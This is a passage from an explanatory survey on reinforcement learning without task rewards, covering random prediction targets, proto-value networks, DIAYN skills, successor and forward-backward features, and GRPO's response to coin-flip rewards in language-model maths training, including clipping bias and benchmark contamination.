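The predictions in step 2 are a version of the successor matrix that uses sets of screens instead of single states. Farebrother and colleagues used sets because an agent almost never sees exactly the same screen twice. The table compares their features with other features frozen in the same way, and with an ordinary DQN agent that trained all its layers for 50 million steps.

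| Game | Untrained features | Earlier random signals | Proto-value networks | Features trained on the score | Ordinary DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 523 | 348 | 15,401 | 13,096 | 2,953 |
| Demon Attack | 123 | 2,408 | 78,671 | 101,851 | 4,428 |
| Q*bert | 172 | 2,611 | 3,503 | 14,394 | 8,310 |
| Space Invaders | 131 | 988 | 871 | 28,808 | 1,466 |
| Breakout | 7 | 334 | 16 | 297 | 96 |
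| Atlantis | 14,270 | 34,212 | 12,760 | 592,373 | 645,495 |

Proto-value networks beat the earlier kind of random signal in 34 of 46 games, and ordinary DQN in 13. The comparison with DQN counts only steps with access to the score, not the recorded play. Features trained on the score did better than proto-value networks in 39 games, so knowing the task is still a large advantage when rewards are available. Each game's score comes from a single pretrained network, so the result for any one game is unreliable.

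A little task information also got into these features. Farebrother and colleagues chose the size of the sets to match how often Atari games typically award points, and the recordings came from agents trained on the score.

### Dynamics, or a network that can still learn

While every reward is zero, a network's features can shrink to nothing, and the network may then struggle to learn when a reward arrives. A random target helps to prevent this, so it could be useful even if the network learns nothing from it about the environment's dynamics.

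*Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) reports evidence of this problem. The researchers measured feature rank, roughly the number of independent ways the features vary across 5,000 screens. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents that also predicted random signals had a higher feature rank and higher scores than agents that didn't. In the version of Pong with hidden losses, one run began to learn only after its features recovered from a collapse.

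Initial Feature Regularization adds extra outputs to the network and trains them to stay close to their initial values. These outputs involve no sums over future steps and no information about which states lead to which, yet the method substantially raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge. Random signals had also seemed to help most in this game, so much of their benefit there may come from preserving the network's ability to learn.

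That explanation doesn't work for the proto-value results, because once the network is frozen, it no longer matters whether its features could still change. Preserving the starting features wouldn't help either, since the untrained network in the table has exactly those features and scores 523 in Asterix, against 15,401 for the network trained on the random sets. The training must have made the features more useful.

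Zheng and colleagues' experiments also favour the account based on dynamics. In six Atari games, they compared their full set of questions with a similarly sized set limited to one step ahead. The one-step questions did worst in every game. If any varied set of targets were enough, they should have done about as well as the full set.

In the frozen test, features trained on the earlier random signals scored below untrained features in both Asterix and Alien (105 against 404 in Alien). These signals can evidently help an agent during training without producing good features on their own, which fits the idea that they mainly prevent collapse. But the choice of policy could also explain the low scores. The network predicts each signal's future sum under the policy that would maximise it, and Farebrother and colleagues' own features became much worse when the targets switched from random moves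 to maximising ones.

A cleaner experiment would give agents the same random signals in the same sparse-reward games, but set the signals' discount factor to zero for half of the agents. Those agents would have to reproduce only the present signal, so any gain they kept couldn't come from learning the dynamics over many steps.

Even for proto-value networks, the quality of the features depends on how the sets are chosen as well as on the dynamics. Farebrother and colleagues also tried defining the sets with a hash function, which assigns screens to sets almost arbitrarily, so that changing one pixel can move a screen to another set. For a small environment with symmetric transitions, they proved that using all sets of a given size leads to the same main directions, whatever the size. This suggests that arbitrary sets should work, but in Atari they produced much worse features than sets defined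 by random convolutional networks, though better ones than no training at all. The random networks put similar-looking screens in the same set, which helps the predictions carry over to new screens.

Random targets may also act as a regulariser by stopping the features from fitting the current value function too closely, as Dabney and colleagues suggested. But the predictions also take up capacity in the network. Lyle and colleagues found that random signals can slow learning in complex games with frequent rewards, presumably because they interfere with the task. In Farebrother and colleagues' tests, the smallest networks did best with 10 or fewer predictions and the largest with 50 to 100, which fits poorly with a theory that assumes infinitely many signals.

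*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists random action-conditional predictions and proto-value networks among the extra predictions a network can be trained to make. A network can also predict its own features at the next step. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that this was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others, and suggests that it helps the network retain information when rewards are uninformative. The predicted features aren't random targets, and they contain task information because the task reward also trains them.

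*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained each agent on many tasks and used predictions only to improve its features, not to plan. It identifies better features as a key reason such agents can handle more tasks. We would expect this from the successor-matrix account, but the study doesn't show that random targets would have worked as well.

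## Training before the task is known: diverse skills and many random rewards

Predicting random signals can improve an agent's features, but it doesn't teach the agent any new behaviour. A designer can also train whole policies before choosing a task. The agent first practises in the environment without a task reward, then adapts when it receives one. It can practise a set of distinct skills, or practise maximising many made-up rewards in the hope that the real one will resemble them.

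### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method for learning skills known as DIAYN. Its policy receives an extra input z, the number of a skill, so one network can behave in many different ways. A second network, the discriminator, looks at a state and guesses which skill the agent is using. Training repeats four steps:

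1. Draw a skill z at random, with equal probabilities, and follow it for a whole episode.
2. In each state s, pay the agent log q(z | s) − log p(z), where q is the probability the discriminator gives to the true skill and p is the probability of drawing that skill.
3. Update the policy to earn more of this reward.
4. Train the discriminator on the states the agent visited, so that its guesses improve.

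With two skills, p is 0.5. If a state doesn't reveal the skill, q is also 0.5 and the reward is 0. The reward rises to 0.59 when q is 0.9, and to log 2 (about 0.69) when the discriminator is certain. Any accidental difference between the skills lets the discriminator guess slightly better than chance, and the policy then gets more reward by widening the difference.

With a perfect discriminator, the average reward equals the mutual information between skills and states:

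I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so I(S; Z) is how much seeing the state reduces uncertainty about the skill. DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible.

DIAYN's preference for random actions matters because skills can maximise mutual information while visiting very few states. Suppose one skill wanders over the top half of a 4 by 4 grid and the other over the bottom half. The skill can be identified from any state, so the mutual information is log 2, the maximum for two skills. If instead one skill stays in a corner by pushing against the wall, and the other does the same in the next cell, the mutual information is still log 2 (ignoring the first few moves), but the agent visits only two cells. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) criticises mutual information for this reason. The preference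 for random actions favours the first solution, because a skill that moves at random needs plenty of room to avoid straying into the other's half.

Simulated robots trained with DIAYN learned to run, hop and flip without any task reward. Some of a one-legged hopper's skills scored at least 1,000 on its standard task, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 for ordinary algorithms trained on the task reward. A four-legged robot learned to walk in many kinds of curves, but never in a straight line.

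Eysenbach and colleagues then took the best skill for each robot's standard task and trained it further on the task reward. On all three robots, it learned faster than a policy starting from random weights. However, their learning curves leave out the steps of practice, which is reasonable only if practice requires few resources or many tasks share it.

Skills can also help when rewards are sparse. In one test, the four-legged robot had to visit five points in order and received a reward only when it reached each one. A controller chose a skill every 100 steps, so five choices covered 500 steps of movement. It outperformed standard algorithms and an algorithm with a novelty bonus, all of which chose every movement individually.

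### Which policies skill learning can't supply

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) analyzes what this kind of skill learning would achieve if training were perfect. It describes each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. If the reward depends only on the state, these shares determine the return, and at least one optimal policy is always extreme, meaning that its shares can't be produced by mixing other policies.

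For example, suppose that an agent in a building with three rooms has three extreme policies:

| Policy | Left room | Middle room | Right room | Divergence from the average skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.62 |
| Keep right | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0.62 |
| Favour the middle | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.04 |

Mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each skill's shares and the average shares over all skills. This divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, so maximising mutual information selects the policies furthest from the average. In this building, it selects "keep left" and "keep right" with equal probability, which gives an average of 45, 10 and 45 per cent. Adding the third policy would lower the mutual information, so the agent never learns it, even though that policy spends twice as much time in the middle room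 as either skill and is therefore the best one for a reward there.

Eysenbach and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Every skill the method learns is optimal for some reward, but it learns at most as many distinct skills as there are states, unless other policies happen to be exactly as far from the average as the learned ones. Asking for more skills only produces duplicates. There can be as many as Aˢ extreme policies, where A is the number of actions and s is the number of states. With two actions and 20 states, the method learns at most 20 distinct skills for up to 1,048,576 extreme policies.

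Their positive result concerns the average of the skills. Suppose the agent starts with one distribution of time over states and must adapt to a new reward. Its penalty is the return it still loses compared with the best policy, plus the divergence between its new distribution and its starting one. The average of the skills is the starting distribution with the lowest worst-case penalty. That penalty equals the mutual information, which is 0.62 in the three rooms. An agent that started from "keep left" would have no upper limit on its penalty, because its starting distribution includes no time in the right-hand room.

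This supports using the skills as a starting point, but not picking one of them as a finished solution. The guarantee also assumes an idealised learner that can shift its distribution directly. A real agent has to find the reward, collect data and work out how changing its network's weights will affect where it goes. The guarantee covers only the worst possible reward, so it doesn't show that the skills are the best preparation for typical tasks.

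### How skills fared in the 2021 benchmark

*URLB*, the benchmark in which agents practised for two million steps and then had 100,000 to learn a task, compared eight methods. Three, including RND, used prediction errors or disagreement between predictions. Two encouraged the agent to visit a wide range of states, and three, including DIAYN, learned skills. The 12 tasks involved a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm.

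The best methods reached 40 to 70 per cent of the score of agents trained on the task for two million steps. The prediction-based and coverage-based methods did best, while no skill method had the highest average score on any task.

*CIC* (2022) offers an explanation for DIAYN's poor results. In DIAYN's original tests, some episodes ended when the robot fell over. DIAYN's reward is positive whenever the discriminator beats chance, so an agent that fell lost future reward and had a reason to learn to balance. The benchmark's episodes always last 1,000 steps, and in them DIAYN learned to hold distinct yoga-like poses, which are enough for the discriminator to tell the skills apart.

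Some of DIAYN's early success may therefore have come from task information in the end-of-episode signal. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) note in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that other researchers have for this reason disputed whether such methods are really unsupervised.

The benchmark's scores are out of date. A year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* reported nearly optimal results. It also pointed out that the environment barely changes between practice and testing, a weakness that favours agents that learn a model of the environment.

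### Rewards built from features

Successor features let an agent reuse what it learns about one reward when it faces another. Suppose that every task reward is a weighted sum of the same features, r = φ · w, where φ lists the features of a state and w lists their weights. For a fixed policy, the value of taking action a in state s is then

Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ · w + γφ₂ · w + γ²φ₃ · w + …]
= E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w
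= ψ(s, a) · w.

The weights are the same at every step, so we can move them outside the average. This leaves the successor features ψ, which are the expected discounted sums of future features. They depend on the environment and the policy, but not on the weights.

Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal whose taste for food and water depends on whether it is hungry or thirsty. Suppose it knows two policies, with these expected future amounts:

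| Policy | Food | Water | Value when hungry, w = (1, 0.2) | Value when thirsty, w = (0.2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the orchard | 5 | 1 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Go to the river | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

When the animal becomes thirsty, it can calculate the new values by multiplication, without visiting either place again. It can also combine the policies it knows by always taking the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues proved that this does at least as well as each policy alone, provided the values are exact.

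However, both policies may be suboptimal for the new weights. To avoid this problem, the agent can draw many random weights z during training and learn a policy that takes z as an input and maximises the reward φ · z. Random Latent Exploration uses a reward of this form as an exploration bonus, whereas here each z is a task the agent might face later.

When the real task arrives, the agent uses linear regression on some states and their rewards to find the best-fitting weights, then runs the policy for those weights. This policy is optimal if the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features and practice was perfect. Researchers call this zero-shot learning because the policy needs no further training, although the agent usually still needs examples of the reward.

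### Choosing features without a task

A few good features can cover many tasks. Imagine an agent on a clock face that can move one hour in either direction. To prepare for a goal at any hour, a designer could use 12 features, one for each position. But Touati and colleagues point out that two are enough:

φ(s) = (cos(2πs/12), sin(2πs/12)).

With these features, regression turns a reward at hour g into one that is highest at g and falls off evenly on both sides. An agent that maximises this reward takes the shortest route to g. This policy is correct even though the real reward, which is zero everywhere except at g, isn't a weighted sum of the two features.

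Forward-backward (FB) representations learn suitable features from the dynamics. They approximate a version of the successor matrix that covers many policies:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′).

Here M measures how often the agent visits s′ after taking action a in state s and then following policy z, relative to how common s′ is in the training data. F summarises where the agent will go, and B describes each state as a destination. Once rewards are available, the agent sets z to the average of r(s)B(s) over its data and follows the matching policy. To reach a known goal, it can set z to B(goal).

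Touati and colleagues compared FB with ten ways of choosing features for a maze and three simulated robots. The agents learned from reward-free recordings collected by task-agnostic exploration methods. For comparison, a standard algorithm learned each task from the same recordings with the rewards added. FB averaged 81 per cent of that algorithm's performance, and 85 per cent on data collected by RND. RND collected its data and FB learned its policies without using the task rewards.

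The next best features, at 74 per cent, were trained to change little from one step to the next while remaining different overall. Features from an untrained network did well on the four-legged robot but not consistently elsewhere. All the environments were deterministic, so the ranking might change where actions have random results.

Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, asked which features give the best average results on random tasks. He considered random goals, dense random rewards, and a few rewards scattered over random states. The same features were best in all three cases. In a deterministic environment with a discount factor close to 1, these features capture smooth, long-range patterns, much like the main directions of the successor matrix. The proof applies only to policies that stay close to a reference policy, and it doesn't provide an algorithm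 for learning the features. But it shows that a designer can sometimes choose the best features knowing very little about the tasks, because the environment's dynamics largely determine which features are best.

### Practising on random reward functions

Weighted sums of features can express only some reward functions. In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) trained agents on a broader mixture. One third of these rewards were for reaching a random goal, one third were random linear functions of the state, and the rest were the outputs of small random neural networks.

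Functional reward encoding (FRE) draws a random reward function and computes its value in a sample of recorded states. An encoder network compresses these state-reward pairs into a short code, and a decoder uses the code to predict the rewards of other states. After this stage, the encoder stays fixed while a policy learns to maximise each random reward given its code. For a new task, the encoder needs only 32 examples of states with their rewards.

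The random functions in the mixture need some regularity that real tasks share. If they were completely random, the no-free-lunch theorems would apply, and 32 examples would give no information about the other states.

Frans and colleagues tested FRE on a four-legged robot in a maze, on two walking or running robots, and on an arm in a kitchen. Some of the results, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

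| Task | FRE | FB | Successor features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: reach a goal | 48.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Maze: move in a given direction | 55.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Maze: rewards from a noise generator | 21.3 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| Walker: move at a given speed | 34 | 64 | 38 |
| Cheetah: move at a given speed | 20 | 51 | 25 |
| Kitchen tasks | 66 | 3 | 1 |
| Average of the three domains | 57 | 24 | 18 |

FRE had the highest average even though the other two methods received 5,120 examples of each reward. The kitchen accounts for much of the gap. Without it, FRE averages about 52 and FB about 35. FB was clearly better at controlling speed.

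Some of the test tasks were also close to the training mixture, such as reaching a goal, which was one of the three kinds of reward used to train FRE. Its lowest score in the maze came on rewards from a noise generator, which had no exact counterpart in training. Still, training on all three kinds gave a higher total score than training on any smaller selection with the same budget, which suggests that variety helps.

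### Behavioural foundation models

Researchers now often call these agents behavioural foundation models. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) defines one as an agent that trains without rewards in a given environment and can then produce approximately optimal policies for many rewards without more learning or planning.

Researchers have extended the approach from simple robots to simulated humanoids. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) combined FB with unlabelled recordings of human movement to encourage the agent to move like a person. The model could control a humanoid on a variety of tasks without further training. *BFM-Zero* (2025) built on the same algorithm, and its model can also improve with a little extra training on a task.

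Much of the complexity in earlier methods may be unnecessary. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) trained features to predict the features of later states and added a penalty to keep them from becoming too similar to one another. This matched or beat more elaborate ways of learning features.

These models still have trouble with sparse rewards. They identify the task from examples of states and their rewards, so they can't identify it if every example has a reward of zero. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) points out that existing methods are given these examples, whereas an ordinary agent has to find the reward by trial and error. The paper proposes using the model's own policies to search for it. Pretraining can therefore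 save the agent from learning a policy from scratch, but the agent still has to explore.

### How task knowledge comes back in

A designer who knows roughly what the tasks will be can easily build that knowledge into training. In one version of DIAYN, the discriminator received only the position of the robot's body, so the skills had to differ in where they went. This improved results on a task that required visiting five points. Similarly, an FB model whose B network takes only the agent's position as input can prepare for any reward that depends only on position, but it can't represent a reward for moving fast.

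Designers can adjust FRE's mixture of rewards in the same way. Frans and colleagues tried adding random functions that depended only on position or only on speed to suit particular tasks. They acknowledge that their standard mixture is somewhat ad hoc. Human recordings can also provide knowledge, by showing which movements people find useful. The humanoid trained on them struggled with movements on the ground, which the recordings rarely covered.

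The constant term −log p(z) in DIAYN's reward can add task information, just as a reward of +1 per step can. It keeps the reward from being negative, which encourages the agent to prolong the episode. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest removing it in environments such as Mountain Car, where the agent should finish quickly.

### When the real task lies outside the family

If the reward isn't a weighted sum of the features, regression finds the closest reward that is. Sometimes this works, as on the clock face, but it can produce the wrong behaviour. Suppose an agent moves along a line with positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and its only feature is its position. For a reward of 1 at position 0, the best weight is zero, so the agent has no reason to go anywhere. For a reward of 1 at position 1, the best weight is 0.1, so the agent walks past the reward to position 2 and stays there.

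Adding a constant and the square of the position as features fixes both cases. The fitted reward is then highest at the true goal for all five positions. But someone who expected goals only at the ends of the line would have had no reason to add them. In Touati and colleagues' maze, agents that used plain coordinates as features failed in the same way as the agent with one feature.

Regression can go wrong even when the features are reasonable. It minimises the average error over the examples, so it may fit many unimportant states well and a few highly rewarded ones badly. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) identifies this as a cause of poor policies and proposes correcting the weights after the initial fit.

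A change in the environment is a more serious problem, because successor features and FB summarise particular dynamics. If a door that was open is now locked, the predicted visits to the room behind it are wrong for every reward. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in small grid worlds, giving agents six episodes to adapt to each task. Behavioural foundation models adapted to new rewards when the environment stayed the same, but failed when it varied. Agents trained explicitly to adapt, using many environments and task rewards, coped better with new environments as their training became more varied, but they needed many reward functions during training to generalise.

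## Random rewards in training language models to reason

The agents in games and robot simulators had to learn nearly everything from their environments. A language model has already trained on a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning starts, so it can write, calculate and program to some extent. In 2025, researchers reported that one such model got much better at mathematics when coin flips decided its rewards. The same kind of reward, white noise, did not help PPO on Atari games.

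### How RLVR and GRPO work

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes its reasoning and a final answer, and the program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete response.

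Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO. It has no value function. Instead, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares them with one another. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose one of four answers is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. The update makes every token in the correct answer more likely and every token in the others less likely. If all four answers get the same reward, the question contributes nothing to the update.

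GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping rule. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The algorithm maximises the average over tokens of

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A],

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the usual ε of 0.2, an answer with a positive advantage stops pushing a token up after a rise of 20 per cent, and one with a negative advantage stops pushing it down after a fall of 20 per cent.

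### Why coin flips should change nothing on average

Ignore clipping for now. Each token contributes A∇ρ to the update, where ∇ρ is the change in the network's weights that would make the token more likely. If a coin decides the rewards, the advantage doesn't depend on what the answer contains, so

E[A∇ρ] = E[A] × E[∇ρ].

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, and the coin flip that sets each reward doesn't depend on the answer, so each answer's expected advantage is zero, and so is the expected update.

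Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), who reported the gains in *Spurious Rewards*, considered the objection that if the model usually answers correctly, most answers rewarded by the coin flip will be correct. Most of the penalised answers will also be correct, so the two effects cancel.

The same conclusion follows from a more general formula in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026). If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects correct ones at rate b, the learning signal shrinks by a factor of

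J = 1 − a − b.

A checker that gives the wrong verdict on 40 per cent of questions has J = 0.2, so its rewards still favour correct answers, but only weakly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B was trained with rewards this noisy and rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. The model learned nothing when the rewards were coin flips, for which a = b = 0.5 and J = 0.

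Even if the expected update is zero, each actual update moves the weights in some direction, so a run may end up better or worse by chance. A consistent gain over many runs would require something that biases the updates.

### What "Spurious Rewards" found

Shao and colleagues used GRPO, with groups of 16 answers, to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model already tuned for mathematics. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The table shows the gains after 300 steps.

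| What earns a reward of 1 | Does the reward use task information? | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Yes | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gives | Yes, since someone has to know that it is wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | No | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | Yes, since the test looks for the answer there | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers may still reinforce useful behavior. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them was probably mostly sound, and the model still had to present an answer that the checker could parse. Of the four rewards, only the coin flip passes the test for containing no task information.

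The model eventually gained 15 to 20 points whether each answer had a 70, 30 or even 0.1 per cent chance of a random reward. At 0.1 per cent, only about one question in each batch of 64 has any rewarded answer, so nearly all the questions contribute nothing to training. With no rewards, the model didn't change.

Other models benefited much less. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, mostly stayed the same or got worse with random rewards. Even the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, which improved with all the other rewards, showed no clear gain from random ones. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller version of the main model, improved more slowly.

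The gain from random rewards also depended on the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a harder mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points with random rewards. On the 2025 edition, which appeared after the model's release, most of that gain disappeared, while true rewards kept a clear advantage. Each edition has only 30 questions, so small differences mean little.

### Code that never runs

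Shao and colleagues looked for an existing behavior that training might have strengthened. Before training, 65 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run it. For example, when asked for the distance between two points, the model wrote a short program, made up the output "10.816653826391969", and correctly answered 3√13.

Answers with code were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for answers without it. Training with coin-flip rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the total score to about 59.5 per cent, accounting for roughly half the observed gain.

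That estimate could be wrong if one group of questions is harder than the other. A better test is to force the model to use code. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the model's score rose by 15.0 points without any training. With the same opening, the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent.

Writing code can't be the only useful habit, though. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without Python, rewarding the use of the box stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still worked about as well on MATH-500. They found that Qwen2.5-Math models also tend to repeat themselves, and that penalising repetition improves their scores.

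The same habit of using code is harmful in other models. Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2 per cent of its answers, but only 39.9 per cent of those answers were correct, compared with 61.5 per cent of the rest. A process that strengthens whatever a model usually does would therefore improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B and make Qwen2.5-7B worse. This would explain how a reward with no task information can raise a score without favouring correct answers in general.

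### How clipping could strengthen a habit

Shao and colleagues propose that the clipping rule turns coin-flip rewards into a consistent push towards common behaviour. The table shows how a coin-flip reward affects a token whose probability has already changed since the model wrote the answer.

| Current probability relative to the old one | Coin gives a reward | Coin gives a penalty | Average push |
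|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |

Clipping pushes a token's probability back when it moves too far in either direction. The limits are proportional to the old probability, but a probability can't exceed 1. A token with an old probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, so clipping never pushes it down. A token with an old probability of 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, and clipping pushes it down once it passes that. Because clipping holds down only the rarer tokens, the model should become more likely to choose the tokens it already chose most often.

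Clipping also pushes the rare token back up if its probability falls below 0.016, so the token loses probability overall only if it hits the upper limit more often than the lower one. There is some reason to expect this, because a network adjusts probabilities by shifting their log-odds, and the upper limit is slightly closer on that scale. Rising from 0.02 to 0.024 takes a shift of 0.19, compared with 0.23 for dropping to 0.016. The bias therefore exists but looks small.

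Clipping also has no effect on the first update from a batch, because every ratio is then exactly 1. Shao and colleagues made eight updates per batch, so clipping could affect only the last seven. They tested its role by removing it in three ways: deleting the rule from the code, using a larger share of the batch for each update, or collecting fewer answers at a time. The last two allow only one update per batch.

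Without clipping, random rewards produced no meaningful gain on average. The average probability of the model's tokens also stayed roughly constant, but it rose with clipping. However, the two methods that removed clipping by making one update per batch made one-eighth as many updates, so they partly test the effect of less training. Deleting the clipping rule doesn't reduce the number of updates, but those runs varied widely and some reached high scores.

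Shao and colleagues presented the clipping mechanism as a conjecture in June 2025 and as the explanation in their revised version of February 2026. Other groups had tested it by then.

### Other algorithms and a choice between two actions

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to check whether training algorithms behave as their mathematics predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, that follow the expected reward more closely than GRPO does. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average of the others and doesn't clip. REBEL fits changes in the model's probabilities to differences in reward. Under both algorithms, performance improved with true rewards but stayed flat with random ones.

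PPO and GRPO, by contrast, changed the model's performance considerably, but not in a consistent direction. GRPO raised performance in one run and lowered it in another that differed only in its random seed.

They then tested the algorithms on a problem without language, a repeated choice between two actions with the same average reward. A basic policy-gradient method favoured neither action, while GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start. This problem contains no code, mathematics or memorised answers, so the drift must come from the algorithm.

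This is good evidence that GRPO favours behaviour the model already has, but it doesn't show that the bias is strong enough to produce a 21-point gain. The flat results with RLOO and REBEL are also evidence against the explanation that any random disturbance tends to improve this model, because those algorithms should then have improved it too.

### Problems the model had seen before

A model that has already seen the test may need only a slight change to produce the answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem exactly for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6 per cent of these incomplete problems correctly. It did not exactly complete any problems from LiveMathBench, a collection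 released in May 2025.

The researchers concluded that MATH-500 problems, probably with solutions, were in the model's training data. To test the effect of random rewards without this contamination, they generated new arithmetic problems from random numbers. Each problem required 5 or 10 calculations. They trained the model on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others.

Rewards for accurate answers steadily improved the model, which eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewards for inaccurate answers quickly destroyed the model's performance.

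Wu and colleagues argue that contamination and clipping work together, with clipping strengthening the answers a model has memorised. Tokens in a memorised answer tend to have high probabilities, like the 0.85 in the earlier example, so clipping never stops them from rising. In a 10-step calculation, a typical token has a probability of about 0.5, with limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and it can reach both.

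The arithmetic test differs from MATH-500 in more than contamination, though. A typical answer is 8586.00036544592, which is hard to get right by imagining a program's output, so random rewards may have failed because the model had no useful but underused habit for these problems. The experiment shows that a strong model doesn't automatically benefit from random rewards, but not that the gains on MATH-500 came from remembering answers.

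Some of Shao and colleagues' observations suggest that Qwen2.5-Math-7B memorised methods instead. The model remained accurate when they changed the numbers in a familiar benchmark problem, which usually changes the correct answer. When they retold the same problem with a different story, the model stopped using code. It seems to have learned to link a certain style of question with a certain way of solving it.

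### Looking for memory inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memory retrieval inside the trained model. They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. On MATH-500, training with rewards for wrong answers lowered the model's perplexity on the correct answers but raised it on the full text, including the question. Both rose in Llama and OLMo models.

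They then copied internal signals from the trained network into the original one, one layer at a time, and checked how often this restored the correct answer. Copying worked well up to layer 20 and then suddenly became much less effective. They inferred from this and other measurements that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of an answer and later layers adapt to it. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons in this part of the network raised or lowered performance on contaminated problems.

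These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation, but they depend on how Yan and colleagues identified memorised problems. They counted a problem as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. A problem the model solved by switching to code would also meet this definition. The layers they found may therefore control a change of method as well as the recall of answers.

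The perplexity measurements came from training on wrong answers, which uses task information, so they may not apply to random rewards. Scores on LiveMathBench rose slightly, and the same problems improved under correct, wrong and random rewards. Yan and colleagues attribute this gain to better formatting and abilities the model already had, which suggests that memorization can't explain all of the improvement.

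### A low starting score

The size of a gain also depends on the score before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. In most of the papers, the starting models scored well below their official or standardised test results. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly evaluated. Possible causes of the low starting scores include the wording of the prompt, the way a program extracts the answer, the limit on answer length and the sampling settings.

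Shao and colleagues' own tests show how much this matters for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These are its scores on MATH-500 before any training:

| Text added to the question | Score |
|---|---|
| The model's default instructions | 49.4% |
| A short label saying that this is a maths problem | 55.8% |
| Detailed instructions from an evaluation study | 61.6% |
| Instructions from another training study | 63.2% |
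| A paragraph of Latin filler text | 68.8% |

The Latin paragraph has nothing to do with mathematics, and it raised the score by 19.4 points. Coin-flip training brought the model to 70.8 per cent, only 2 points higher. (Shao and colleagues note that not every random text helps, and they don't explain why this one did.)

Wu and colleagues found a similar effect with the chat template, the markers that show where a user's message begins and ends. The original Qwen2.5-Math-7B had never trained on these markers and scored much lower with them. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to its score without them.

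So a large part of the 21.4 points probably reflects a bad starting point. The effect was still real, because rewarding the model by coin flip changed its behaviour in a useful way. But a different prompt could also produce this change, so the model probably hadn't learned new mathematics.

### Gains without clipping

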